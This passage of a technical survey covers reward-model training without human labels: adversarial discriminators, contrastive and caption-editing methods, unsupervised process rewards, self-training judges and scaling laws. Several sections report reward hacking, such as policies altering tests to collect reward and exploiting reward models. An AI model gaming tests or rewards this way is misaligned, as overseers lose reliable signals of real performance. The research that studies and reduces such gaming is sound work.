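The student outscored the teacher even though it was trained to resemble the teacher, perhaps partly because its responses were longer. They averaged 439 tokens, compared with 329 for the teacher and 322 for the student before training, and language models used as judges often favour longer responses. So GAD improved the student's ratings without making it fully match the teacher's behaviour.

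### One model as generator and critic

Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO), a method from Cai and colleagues, learns from expert answers alone and uses a single language model as both the policy and the critic. As the critic, the model reads an expert's answer and a generated one side by side, reasons about them, and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie.

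In one of the best settings, the critic received a reward of 1 for a right choice and 0.55 for a tie, so declaring a tie had a higher expected reward whenever the critic was less than 55% sure of its choice. The policy received 0.6 for a tie, which gave it a steady reward when the critic would otherwise have guessed at random. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with RARO solved 41.3% of problems from DeepMath, a mathematics dataset. The figure fell to 38.6% without ties and to 36.9% when the critic was given only one answer.

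At 7 billion parameters, RARO scored 57.5% on DeepMath. The best other method that trained without a checker scored 49.3%, and training with a checker scored 66.2%. In poetry, where no checker exists, GPT-5 judged RARO's poems better than the expert's 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% for a model trained by imitation. RARO's clearest weakness is that it still trails training with a checker on mathematics. It also needed more training steps than training with a checker on a simpler arithmetic task.

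The trained critic can also run a knockout tournament among the policy's own answers without a reference, which POLAR can't do. With 16 answers per problem, this raised the 1.5B model's accuracy on DeepMath to 53.6%.

### Combining a discriminator with a checker

Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (VARL), from Damani and colleagues, uses a checker and human demonstrations. It multiplies the checker's score by the discriminator's output $D$, so a wrong answer gets no reward however human it looks, and a right answer gets more reward if it resembles what a person would write.

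A model trained with only a checker learned to fix bugs by rewriting whole programs. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping edits about as small as a human programmer's. In a version of Countdown-Code where the model could get its reward by altering the test, VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, and the model cheated about 1% of the time, although a tenth of the demonstrations contained cheating. Models trained with the checker after imitation cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a KL penalty. Cheating appeared briefly around step 30 of VARL's training, then faded, probably because the discriminator had learned to classify it as the model's work.

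VARL's weakness is that it needs both kinds of supervision. With the discriminator alone, the model learned to make small edits but its accuracy at fixing bugs didn't improve. The result on Countdown-Code was broadly the same, which seems to conflict with RAL's results on that task. However, RAL used clean demonstrations, gave the judge the rules, and showed it only the expression and whether the test had changed, all of which make correctness easier to detect.

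### Choosing what the discriminator can see

Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations (PARED), by Wiliński and colleagues, restricts the discriminator's input further. It reduces each response to eight numbers: another language model's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, the shares of five topics, and the length. The discriminator is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, so a developer can read its weights.

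The demonstrations were 4,000 responses by GPT-5.1, half of them written for adults and half for children. After imitating them, a 3-billion-parameter model won 79.0% of comparisons with its original version. Further training with PARED raised this to 85.8%. A policy can't learn anything that isn't reflected in the eight numbers, however. PARED also worked less well with a Gemma model, reaching 61.8%, while simply rewarding the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings reached 75.9%.

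### Does a stronger discriminator always help?

GAD's experiments with size contradict RAL's. When Chi and colleagues replaced a 3B student's 3B discriminator with a 7B one, the student's score fell from 48.9 to 47.8. A 7B student's score went from 50.8 to 50.5 when they moved to a 14B discriminator. They conclude that the student and discriminator should be evenly matched.

RAL's update gate could explain the difference. It limits updates to the judge when the judge's accuracy gets too high, while GAD has only the warm-up. The difference could also come from the tasks. A more capable judge can find arithmetic errors that a weaker one misses, but in open conversation it may use the extra capacity to recognise GPT-5-Chat's phrasing. Training RAL's largest judges without the gate would help separate these explanations.

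If the judge's size does matter, training will require a lot of compute. The grant experiment used a judge about seven times as large as the generator, although developers can discard the judge after training.

### Keeping the game from going in circles

A discriminator that trains only on the policy's latest output can forget what it learned about earlier output. In RARO, the policy cycled through a fixed set of tricks, each of which worked again once the critic had forgotten it. Cai and colleagues therefore took half of the critic's examples from a store of past answers. Removing this store lowered performance more than any other change they tried, cutting the 1.5B model's accuracy on DeepMath from 41.3% to 35.4%.

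In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) added a similar store to GAD without increasing the number of comparisons the discriminator trained on. The students' win rates improved by 1 to 2 percentage points. The discriminator's accuracy on new responses also fluctuated less, dropping below chance once instead of six times.

Including the student's earlier responses in the discriminator's training data makes the reward react less to any one version of the student. In the paper's example, a teacher gives response A 80% of the time and response B otherwise, while the student's latest version gives A only 20% of the time. The ideal scores for A and B then differ by 2.77. If half of the student's responses come from a history in which it gave A and B equally often, the difference shrinks to 2.01, and the reward still favours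 A.

Old responses also distort the reward. Suppose the earlier expert gives A 80% of the time, and half of the policy's samples always come from a fixed history with equal shares of A and B. Even if the current policy gives only A, the ideal $D$ is 0.52 for A and 0.44 for B, so the reward never pushes the policy back towards 80%. Ma and colleagues limit this bias by keeping only recent comparisons, as RAL does, while RARO keeps every past answer.

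None of these measures makes training fully stable. RARO's rewards still oscillated on poetry, and the share of evaluators fooled by RAL's grant abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered. Damani and colleagues say they reduced the instability in VARL through engineering effort but did not eliminate it.

### Do discriminators only learn length and formatting?

A discriminator relies on whatever difference is easiest to detect, and length and layout are easier to detect than quality. A policy trained against it might therefore learn to match the expert's length and layout without getting any better.

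When VARL's discriminator was given whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the policy's stories swung up and down during training. Replacing the stories with short descriptions of their plot, style and tone made training steadier and raised the reward. A frozen discriminator is even more vulnerable to this problem. In a version of GAD with a frozen discriminator, the student was producing responses of up to 1,300 tokens after about 300 steps.

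Bou and colleagues reply that such cues lose their value. For example, once the generated answers are as long as the references, the judge can no longer use length to tell them apart and has to find a deeper difference. On this view, training the judge and the policy together works as a curriculum that moves from surface features to substance.

PARED tests the first half of this argument most directly, because its weights are visible. The discriminator scored longer responses higher. With the discriminator frozen, the policy's average response length grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator ranked a demonstration above one of the policy's responses in only about 8% of pairs. When the team kept refitting the discriminator, the average length stayed near 648 tokens. The team also ran both versions without length as a feature. The table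 shows how often each trained policy beat the original model.

| Features | Starting point | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| With length | Original model | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| With length | After imitation | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Without length | Original model | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Without length | After imitation | 83.7% | 84.6% |

Refitting the discriminator restored the performance of the policy that had started from imitation. Hiding the length from the discriminator worked about as well, and with the length hidden, freezing the discriminator did almost no harm. For the policy that started from the original model, refitting recovered less than a third of the performance lost to the length feature. Apparently, a cue can keep doing harm while the policy is still learning to match it.

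The second half of the argument, that the judge moves on to substance, has less support. RAL's results on arithmetic and chemistry show that a judge can learn to recognise correct answers, but a bare number or formula has almost no style, so the judge had few easier cues to learn first. GAD offers some evidence from ordinary conversation. The student trained by imitation shared more short word sequences with the teacher than GAD's student did, yet got lower ratings. In the grant experiment, Bou and colleagues noticed that later abstracts had more coherent hypotheses and better-matched experiments, but they based this on reading a selection of them.

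A stricter test would use long written answers that can also be checked against a hidden answer key, such as full solutions to mathematics problems. If the argument is right, correctness should keep rising after the solutions' length and layout match those of the references.

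## Other ways to train reward models with few or no preference labels

POLAR and the co-trained discriminators learn from the source of a response. Other methods base their comparisons on which text actually followed an opening, which caption was altered, which verdict a language model assigns the highest probability, or how a user reacted. Each of these indicates quality only under some assumption. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey that sorts rewards by where their criterion comes from, notes that even signals taken from a model itself may depend on references, rules or environments that people made.

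### Real continuations against mismatched ones

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, trained reward models on web pages about mathematics. They cut each passage into an opening $x_i$ and a continuation $y_i$. In a batch of $B$ passages, the reward model scores every opening with every continuation, and the real continuation counts as the winner over the other $B-1$:

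$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{B(B-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i} -\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_i)-r_\theta(x_i,y_j)\big).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss averaged over all mismatches. A batch of 32 passages gives 992 comparisons without any human labeling.

Van den Oord and colleagues showed that the ideal score is the logarithm of how much more likely a continuation is after this opening than in general. In POLAR's pre-training, both candidates continue the same prompt, so their subject does little to distinguish them. Here the subject can be almost enough to match a continuation to its opening, because a continuation about triangles obviously belongs to an opening about triangles. The method relies on harder cases to teach the network something closer to quality, such as whether one line of a calculation follows from the last.

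One of the team's experiments suggests that training on harder cases matters. Accuracy on the mathematics questions of RewardBench 2, a benchmark of ranked responses, rose by 16.1 points when they cut passages anywhere, including mid-sentence, but by 4.6 when they cut only between sentences. The team attributes the gap to the stricter rule discarding many passages and leaving each batch with unrelated pages, while the looser rule kept neighbouring pieces of the same page together, which are harder to tell apart. This is plausible, but the experiment changed both the cuts and the mix of pages, so their effects can't be separated.

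Training used only 11 million tokens, about 1/300,000 of POLAR-7B's corpus. With Llama-3.2-3B as the network, the overall score on RewardBench 2 rose by 7.7 points. The safety score rose by 5.4 points, even though all the training text was about mathematics. Both gains are relative to the same network with a random scoring layer and were measured at the best point of the run.

Fan and colleagues then trained two Llama policies with a 7-billion-parameter version of their reward model. As a control, they used the same network with a random, untrained scoring layer. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two mathematics tests. Skywork-V2 is a family of reward models trained on 26 million curated preference pairs.

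| Source of the reward | MATH, 3B policy | GSM8K, 3B policy | MATH, 8B policy | GSM8K, 8B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.8 | 78.9 | 42.3 | 87.6 |
| Random scoring layer | 39.9 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 87.9 |
| Trained on web text | 42.0 | 82.3 | 43.7 | 88.6 |
| Skywork-V2 3B | 43.9 | 81.9 | 46.5 | 88.4 |
| Skywork-V2 8B | 41.9 | 83.3 | 44.7 | 88.2 |

The web-trained model did only slightly better than the random layer in the second row, although it looks competitive with Skywork. On MATH, the smaller policy gained 15.2 points with the web-trained reward and 13.1 with the random layer, so learning from web text added about 2 points. It added between 0.7 and 1.1 points in the other three columns. The web-trained model beat the random layer in all four columns, so this small signal is probably real.

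The team also added a penalty on the square of every score, which keeps scores near zero and stops them from shifting arbitrarily between prompts. The penalty lowered the peak gain on mathematics questions from 16.9 to 16.4 points. But it raised the gain from best-of-N selection from 2.8 to 5.4 points, perhaps because a single abnormally high score can ruin a best-of-N choice.

### Captions with one fact changed

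*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan et al., October 2026) extended the idea to images. Its reward model takes an image and a caption as input. The preferred caption comes from the web, and the rejected one is usually the same caption edited by a simple program, for example to change a red fence to a blue one. The edit keeps the author and style the same, and often the length, so the changed fact is the main difference the model can detect.

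The team kept the underlying model, Qwen3-VL, frozen. The reward is a weighted sum of the activations in one of its intermediate layers, averaged over the words of the caption, and only the weights in this sum are trained. The 2-billion-parameter version has 2,048 of them. Using an intermediate layer instead of the last one added 5.8 points, although the team needed a labelled benchmark to choose the layer.

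On VL-RewardBench, a benchmark of ranked responses about images, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.4%, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o. On another benchmark, prompting the frozen Qwen3-VL to pick the better response scored higher than the trained layer (64.6% against 59.9%), but prompting takes more computation.

Two failed experiments are as informative as the main result. In the first, the losing captions all came from other images, the closest equivalent of mismatched web continuations. The reward model reached 99% accuracy in training but did worse on the benchmark than the untrained model. The team thinks it had learned to rely on length and style, a shortcut that editing the same caption mostly removes. In the second, the team trained the reward model to tell human captions from a policy's captions of the same images. This model, a policy discriminator in its simplest form,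 scored 36% on a benchmark where guessing gives 50%. When it chose among a policy's captions, it picked the ones with more invented objects. Li and colleagues attribute this failure to differences in length and style between the human and policy captions. POLAR's human rankings and the retraining of co-trained discriminators both guard against this failure, but the experiment used neither.

An altered caption can serve as the rejected example in a preference pair even if some of the original captions are wrong. In a simplified model, Li and colleagues show that the reward model still learns the right order if more than half of the originals are correct. But it learns specifically to recognise the kinds of alteration in its training data. They trained one reward model on edits that CLIP, another image model, could detect easily and another on edits it could hardly detect. The two scored about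 the same on the benchmark used for development (59.7% and 60.3%). The model trained on hard-to-detect edits was better at detecting invented content (78.4% to 72.0%) but worse at reasoning (56.8% to 63.4%).

None of these models helped choose better captions from a policy's own samples. With 16 candidates per image, the chosen captions mentioned absent objects about as often as the policy's default caption. The team then collected 3,462 pairs of the policy's own right and wrong outputs, labelled by automatic checks, and retrained the scoring layer on them. The share of chosen captions that mentioned an absent object was then 5.1 points lower than the share of default captions that did. The automatic check used for labelling also measured this improvement, so the result covers only objects that the check can recognise. On VL-RewardBench, the retrained model scored 61.5%, below the 66.9% of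 the 2-billion-parameter model trained on altered captions.

### Finding the first wrong step

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, not just the whole response, and training one usually requires experts to label the steps. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, replaced the experts' labels with a language model's probabilities. They insert a plus sign after each step assumed to be right and a minus sign after the first step assumed to be wrong, then add up the log probabilities the model assigns to those signs.

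Suppose a solution has two steps, and the model assigns a probability of 90% to a plus after the first step and 60% to a minus after the second. The hypothesis that the first error is in the second step scores $\ln 0.9+\ln 0.6=-0.62$. "No error" scores $\ln 0.9+\ln 0.4=-1.02$, and an error in the first step scores $\ln 0.1=-2.30$, so the best guess is that the first error is in the second step.

The team scored several marked solutions in one sequence, so that earlier ones could serve as examples for later ones. Marking every solution in the same place could raise the total score regardless of where the errors were, so the team had to correct for this. They then trained a process reward model to choose the marks with the highest joint score. After training, the model evaluates each solution separately.

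On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a mathematical solution, the trained model scored between 39.8 and 58.3 on four sets of problems. Without the training, the same language model scored between 26.6 and 49.8 when judging each solution on its own. When choosing the best of eight answers, the trained model averaged 60.1% correct, compared with 60.0% for a version trained on expert labels and 60.8% for the best supervised competitor. These three averages are so close that the test may not separate good process reward models from mediocre ones.

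The differences between them were clearer in reinforcement learning. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy averaged 47.3% on three mathematics tests when trained with the unsupervised model, and 43.2% when trained with a checker with access to the answers. When the policy was a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, it exploited the reward model trained on expert labels within 50 training steps, but did not exploit the unsupervised one at any point in the run. The unsupervised model eventually failed with a third policy, and Gadetsky and colleagues haven't established why it was more robust in the other cases.

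The method assumes that the steps a language model assigns high probability are mostly correct. If the model assigns high probability to a kind of step that is wrong, nothing in the training reveals the mistake.

### Training a judge on unlabelled responses

The reward models described so far give each response a number. A generative reward model instead reads a prompt with two responses and writes A or B to pick the better one, sometimes after an explanation. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) trains such a model in two stages. In the first, the network learns to write two responses to a prompt, without labels for which is better. Learning the range of possible responses this way is meant to reduce the number of labels the network needs to compare them. In the second stage, it is trained on labelled pairs as usual.

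With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, GRAM's accuracy on the original RewardBench was 11.0 points higher than that of a conventional reward model and 5.1 points higher than that of an ordinary generative one. The first stage doesn't deserve all the credit. GRAM also used label smoothing, which treats each label as only, say, 90% certain, and the team describes this as critical. If $z$ is the gap between the network's raw scores for the right and wrong letters, and $\epsilon$ is the doubt about the label, the smoothed loss works out as

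$$-\log\sigma(z)+\epsilon z.$$

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, which always falls as the gap grows. The second penalizes large gaps. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2, where the model is 90% confident, so training no longer pushes it towards certainty.

GRAM-R2, the successor, adds explanations and uses the reward model's own verdicts as labels. Wang and colleagues first trained a separate model to explain a given verdict, using 40,500 human comparisons with written reasons. This explanation model wrote explanations for a million labelled pairs, and the reward model trained on these. In each of three rounds of self-training, the reward model then judged half a million unlabelled pairs, the explanation model explained the verdicts, and the reward model trained again on the enlarged collection. To limit errors, the team took a majority vote over repeated judgements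 and dropped low-confidence verdicts.

GRAM-R2 scored 85.7% on RM-Bench, compared with 79.2% for a generative reward model trained on the same labelled data. The 6.9-point gain reported in the paper's introduction matches the version that takes 16 votes per comparison. The result is weaker evidence that reward models can do without labels, because GRAM-R2 used more than a million of them. Most of the improvement had also come by the time the training data reached 1.5 million examples, and the full collection contained a million labelled pairs.

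*Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024) applied self-training to reward models before the team did, although the team believes that it was the first. In the 2024 paper, a reward model labelled new pairs, kept the ones it was most confident about and trained on them. It performed nearly as well as a model trained on the same amount of fully labelled data. Both methods assume that confident labels are usually right. Voting removes random errors but not consistent biases, so a reward model that consistently favours long answers will still choose them in all 16 votes.

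### Turning comparisons into rewards

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each response, but a judge that only compares pairs doesn't give one. GRAM compares each response with a reference written by a language model, and uses the predicted probability that the response is better than the reference as the reward. Such judges often favour a response because of its position in the pair, so GRAM presents the pair in both orders and averages the results.

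This works poorly when the judge reasons before it answers. By the end of its reasoning, it has usually settled on one letter, so the probability is close to 0 or 1 and no longer shows how much better one response is. *RRC* (ranking-based reward construction; Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore ignores the probabilities and counts wins. In one version, the judge compares the policy's responses to a prompt with each other, and each response's reward is the number of others it beats. In the other, the judge compares each response with a fixed set of "anchor" responses from a reference policy.

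The judge's verdicts can contradict each other. If the judge picks A over B in seven of eight votes, B over C in six and C over A in five, no set of scores can satisfy all three majorities. RRC accepts the majorities in order of strength, starting with the strongest, and rejects any that would complete a cycle. Here it rejects C over A, so the ranking is A, B, C.

The researchers tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy that reasoned before answering, and with reward models of the same size trained on 40,500 labelled comparisons.

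| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned starting policy) | 27.4 | 38.8 |
| Conventional reward model | 33.2 | 42.0 |
| Generative judge, probability of the verdict | 35.8 | 41.2 |
| Generative judge, wins against other samples | 38.7 | 46.4 |
| Generative judge, wins against anchors | 39.4 | 47.8 |
| Generative judge, wins against anchors, eight votes | 41.3 | 48.6 |

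Counting wins worked better than using probabilities with the same kind of judge, which is good evidence that the conversion into rewards had been wasting information. Without anchors, win counts probably don't show how large the differences in quality are, although the team argues that they do. If the verdicts are consistent, eight responses always get 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0 wins, whether they are nearly identical or very different. Anchors do better because the share of anchors a response beats estimates how often it would beat the reference policy.

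Anchors also don't necessarily require fewer comparisons, although the paper suggests they do. Comparing eight responses with each other takes 28 comparisons, while comparing each of them with eight anchors takes 64. Anchors reduce the number of comparisons only when the policy generates many more responses than there are anchors.

### Reactions in real conversations

*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) derives ratings of chatbot responses from users' replies in WildChat, a large public collection of conversations. In a sample of 10,000 user replies, 82% contained no clear feedback, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. The team had a language model sort users' reactions into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and discarded the unclear middle level. To find more positive cases, they also counted relevant follow-up questions as a sign of approval.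 This left 186,000 responses, each with a rating from 1 to 4.

A reward model can be trained on ratings of single responses, without preference pairs. It estimates the probabilities that a rating is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and its score is 1 plus their sum. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, this score has the same meaning across prompts, so a developer could reject every response that scores below 2. WorldPM was trained on forum votes, which also record people's reactions.

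The 8-billion-parameter WildReward scored 86.0% on RewardBench, well below the 95.1% of a 70-billion-parameter model trained on preference pairs. But on the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style, it scored 69.7%, compared with 62.8% for the best competitor. When the team used WildReward to pick training pairs from a Llama policy's latest responses, the policy's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6. The average rose to 60.4 with ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, and to only 58.6 with pairs collected before training began.

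Users also complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request. The team found 572 such complaints and corrected their ratings, about 0.3% of the data. Without the corrections, a smaller version of the reward model learned to favour answering almost regardless of the request. Its accuracy at preferring a justified refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, while its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to a harmless request rose from 72.0% to 97.0%.

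### What each signal identifies

Suppose a student asks a chatbot to check a proof that divides by zero in step 3. Response A says that step 3 divides by zero. Response B says that the proof is correct and elegant. Response C wrongly says that the error is in step 2.

| Signal | What it identifies | Likely ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Users' reactions | Approval | B may beat A, because students enjoy praise |
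| Real against mismatched continuations | Plausibility as text in this context | A and C beat B, which would suit almost any proof |
| Probabilities of right and wrong steps | Correctness, as far as the language model can detect it | A beats B and C |
| Same-policy recognition | Likeness to a target policy | Depends on the target |

Response A is the most correct, but B may win more approval. If the student thanks the chatbot for B and argues with A, a reward model trained on those reactions learns to prefer B, unless someone checks the complaints as Peng and colleagues did for refusals. A reward model trained to judge plausibility avoids that mistake but may not separate A from C, since both are about this proof and sound like a teacher's comment. To rank them, it has to follow the algebra, and training on mismatched pages rewards that skill only when easier clues are not enough.

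When a reward model scores responses by how closely their policy matches the reference's, the best response depends on the reference. POLAR would probably score A highest if the reference came from a careful model that found the error in step 3, and B highest if it came from a model that flatters its users. Preferring B in the second case would be correct by POLAR's own criterion.

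## How training loss falls with parameters, compute and data

Labels that need no annotators are useful mainly because developers can make far more of them. How much this helps depends on how quickly a reward model improves with more data, parameters and compute. In 2025, Dou and colleagues found that larger versions of POLAR are steadily better at recognising policies. The same year, a team led by Alibaba's Qwen group trained reward models on forum votes and found that the loss fell on some tests but stayed flat or rose on others.

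### Power laws

A power law says that a loss $L$ depends on a resource $X$, such as the number of parameters, as

$$L = A\,X^{-\alpha}.$$

Each tenfold increase in $X$ multiplies the loss by the same factor, $10^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha=0.05$, the factor is 0.89, so a loss of 0.50 falls to 0.45 and then to 0.40.

Taking logarithms gives $\log L = \log A - \alpha\log X$, a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. To fit the law, researchers train several models, plot the logarithm of the loss against the logarithm of the resource, and choose the line with the smallest total squared error, as *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does for language models.

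Kaplan and colleagues made such fits popular in 2020 with a study of language models. The exponents they found are small, so each doubling of the model or the dataset lowered the loss by only a few percent, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Developers still value the fits because they can use cheap small models to predict how well an expensive large one will do.

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the law with an extra term, $L = L_\infty + A X^{-\alpha}$. The constant $L_\infty$ is the loss that remains however large the model becomes. Only the loss in excess of $L_\infty$ forms a straight line on log-log axes.

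### POLAR's two laws

Dou and colleagues trained five reward models of 50 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 54 billion tokens. They measured the validation loss, which is the pre-training loss on examples kept out of training, and fitted one law for the number of parameters $N$ and one for the training compute $C$:

$$L = 0.9\,N^{-0.0425}, \qquad L = 2.4\,C^{-0.0342}.$$

The fits have an $R^2$ of 0.9886 and 0.9912, where 1 would mean that every point is exactly on the line.

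| Increase | Fall in loss, parameters | Fall in loss, compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| 10 times | 9.3% | 7.6% |
| 100 times | 17.8% | 14.6% |
| 1,000 times | 25.4% | 21.0% |

Halving the loss would take about 12 million times the parameters or 630 million times the compute. For example, halving a loss of 0.40 would raise the probability that the reward model typically assigns to the right candidate from 67% to 82%.

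The paper's text doesn't state the units of $N$ and $C$. The percentages don't depend on the units, because changing them alters only the constant in front, but the losses do. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that a law should never predict a higher loss than that of a model that has learned nothing, which is 0.693 here. If $N$ were in millions, the smallest POLAR model would have a loss of 0.76, so $N$ probably counts single parameters. The law for $N$ then gives the billion-parameter model a loss of 0.37. But if $C$ counts single operations, at about 6 per parameter and token, the law for $C$ gives 0.48 as the best loss for the compute needed to train that model on 54 billion tokens. These two losses conflict, so at least one law must use a different unit or a different way of measuring.

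### Could the loss have a floor?

Neither law includes a minimum loss, so both imply that the loss approaches zero as resources grow. It can't, because different policies sometimes write the same response. In the earlier toy case with two policies and three responses, the lowest possible average loss is about 0.54.

A high $R^2$ is weak evidence against a floor. Suppose the true curve had a floor of 0.30 and passed through the losses that the first law gives for 50 million and 1 billion parameters, 0.424 and 0.373. Five models spaced evenly along that curve on a logarithmic scale would fit a law without a floor with an $R^2$ of 0.997, higher than Dou and colleagues report. The two curves would differ by less than 0.003 over this range, because a 20-fold increase in parameters lowers the loss by only 12%, and such a short section of a gentle curve is almost straight. At a trillion parameters,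 the law without a floor gives a loss of 0.28, while the curve with a floor gives 0.32.

Testing the law on larger models would help show whether it holds beyond the sizes used to fit it. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) gives a margin of error for each fitted number and checks its law on a 1.7-billion-parameter model left out of the fit. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) checks a language-model law on models 2 to 20 times larger than any in its fit.

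Dou and colleagues report no such check, although they released two suitable models, POLAR-1.8B and POLAR-7B, and include loss curves for both in the paper's appendix. POLAR-7B used about 470 times as much compute as a billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens, so the second law predicts that its loss should be 19% lower. The law also predicts a loss about 9% below POLAR-1.8B's.

### The missing law for data

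POLAR makes training data easy to obtain, but the team did not fit a scaling law for it. The law for parameters assumes enough data. When data is scarce, a larger network can overfit and end up with a higher validation loss, as *Practical Scaling Laws* points out.

Without a scaling law for data, developers can't work out how to divide their compute between a larger reward model and more text. For language models, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, they would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much data. Dou and colleagues increased model size and data nearly fourfold each between their two released models, but we can't tell from the published fits whether this was a good division.

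A separate law for data might not be enough either, because *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* found that the benefit of more data depends partly on model size. The released POLAR models were trained on more than 500 tokens per parameter, while the largest model in the fit was trained on at most 54.

### Rules for learning rate and batch size

The team also fitted rules for two training settings. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the parameters, and the batch size is the number of examples behind each update. With $D_p$ for the tokens that the starting language model had already trained on and $D_{rm}$ for POLAR's own pre-training tokens, the rules are

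$$\text{learning rate} = 0.0002306\,N^{0.011}\,D_p^{-0.666}\,D_{rm}^{0.339}, \qquad \text{batch size} = 31.9\,N^{0.069}\,D_{rm}^{0.530}.$$

Increasing the number of parameters tenfold raises the learning rate by less than 3%. Doubling the starting model's earlier training lowers it by 37%, perhaps because large updates would damage what a well-trained network has learned. The batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of POLAR data.

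Dou and colleagues say all quantities are in millions, but this seems to be a mistake. With tokens in millions, the second rule gives POLAR-1.8B a batch size of about 79,000, but the team used 1,940. With tokens in billions and parameters in millions, both rules come within about 4% of the settings used for the two released models. The batch sizes used for those models, 1,940 and 4,343, are well above the range of 128 to 1,024 that the team searched to find the rule.

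### Learning from forum votes

POLAR's scaling laws describe how well a model recognises policies. Developers want to know whether scaling also makes a reward model better at judging responses. The Qwen study measured this directly, but with a different kind of label.

Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic had already proposed training on forum votes first in 2021. In their method, called preference model pre-training, a reward model learns from public forums such as StackExchange before it learns from a small set of human comparisons. They found that this first stage reduced the number of human comparisons needed and helped with different sets of comparisons, and that training on pairs worked better than training on full rankings. They tested it with only about 5,000 human comparisons and did not study how the first stage improves with scale.

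*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied this using pairs of answers to the same forum question. It treated the answer with the higher count of upvotes minus downvotes as the winner, adding one upvote if the asker had accepted the answer. The reward model was trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and was given no reference.

To choose a data source, they trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites. The StackExchange model reached 84.4% on RewardBench, compared with 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board reached 83.3%, so some of what it learned from votes about mathematics also applies to chat and safety.

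The team also concluded that the size of the vote gap makes no difference, but their results were mixed. Pairs at least 11 votes apart gave a higher score on RewardBench than pairs one or two votes apart (85.2% against 79.9%), but a lower score on RM-Bench (71.1% against 75.2%).

The main experiment used about 15 million pairs collected from StackExchange, or 30 billion tokens. Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters each trained on every pair once, all at the same learning rate. This fits POLAR's finding that model size hardly affects the best learning rate.

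About four-fifths of the way through training, the 72-billion-parameter model's loss dropped suddenly while its gradients spiked. Wang and colleagues call this "a moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had found a more general representation of preferences. That is possible, but the drop happened only once, in a single run, and they don't show that test results improved at the same point.

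### Three kinds of test

During training, the team measured the Bradley–Terry loss on 12 test sets unrelated to StackExchange, which they sorted by what the labels show. Adversarial tests pair a good response with one that looks good but contains a planted error or misses the point. Objective tests use a program or an answer key to determine which response is correct. In subjective tests, the labels show which response a person or an AI judge preferred.

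| Tests | 1.5B model | 7B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3 sets) | Loss falls | Loss falls | Loss falls |
| Objective (6 sets) | No improvement on any | Falls slightly on some, rises on harder ones | Falls on all |
| Subjective (3 sets) | No downward trend | No downward trend | No downward trend |

The adversarial result is encouraging with regard to over-optimisation, because policies often exploit a reward model with responses that only look good. The team suggests that reward models have such weaknesses partly because they are trained on too little data.

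On the objective tests, the 7-billion-parameter model improved a little at judging short programs and instruction following, but its loss rose on a harder coding test and on graduate-level science questions. Only the largest model improved on every test. Wang and colleagues call this emergence, meaning an ability that appears only above a certain size. We can't tell whether the ability appears suddenly or grows gradually, because they tested only three sizes, with a tenfold gap between the upper two. They describe the falling losses as power laws but give no exponents in the main text, so we can't compare the rate of improvement with POLAR's.

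The subjective tests are the troubling case because developers most need a reward model for tasks with no answer key. Wang and colleagues make this point, noting that rule-based checks and retrieval now cover many objective tasks. They say progress on subjective tasks probably depends more on better annotation than on more pre-training data.

### Does style explain the flat curves?

The team thinks that WorldPM loses a bias that the tests share as it gets larger. To measure this, they described the style of each response by its length and its numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. They then predicted each test label from a weighted sum of the difference between WorldPM's scores for the two responses and the difference in their style. If people prefer longer answers, the style term accounts for that preference, which makes the test of WorldPM's scores fairer.

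Early in training, WorldPM relied heavily on answer length. On StackExchange pairs where the longer answer had won, its accuracy was 82% almost from the start. On pairs where the shorter answer had won, its accuracy started at 57% and rose slowly, while accuracy on the first group stayed about the same. Larger models and longer training both weakened the link between its predictions and length.

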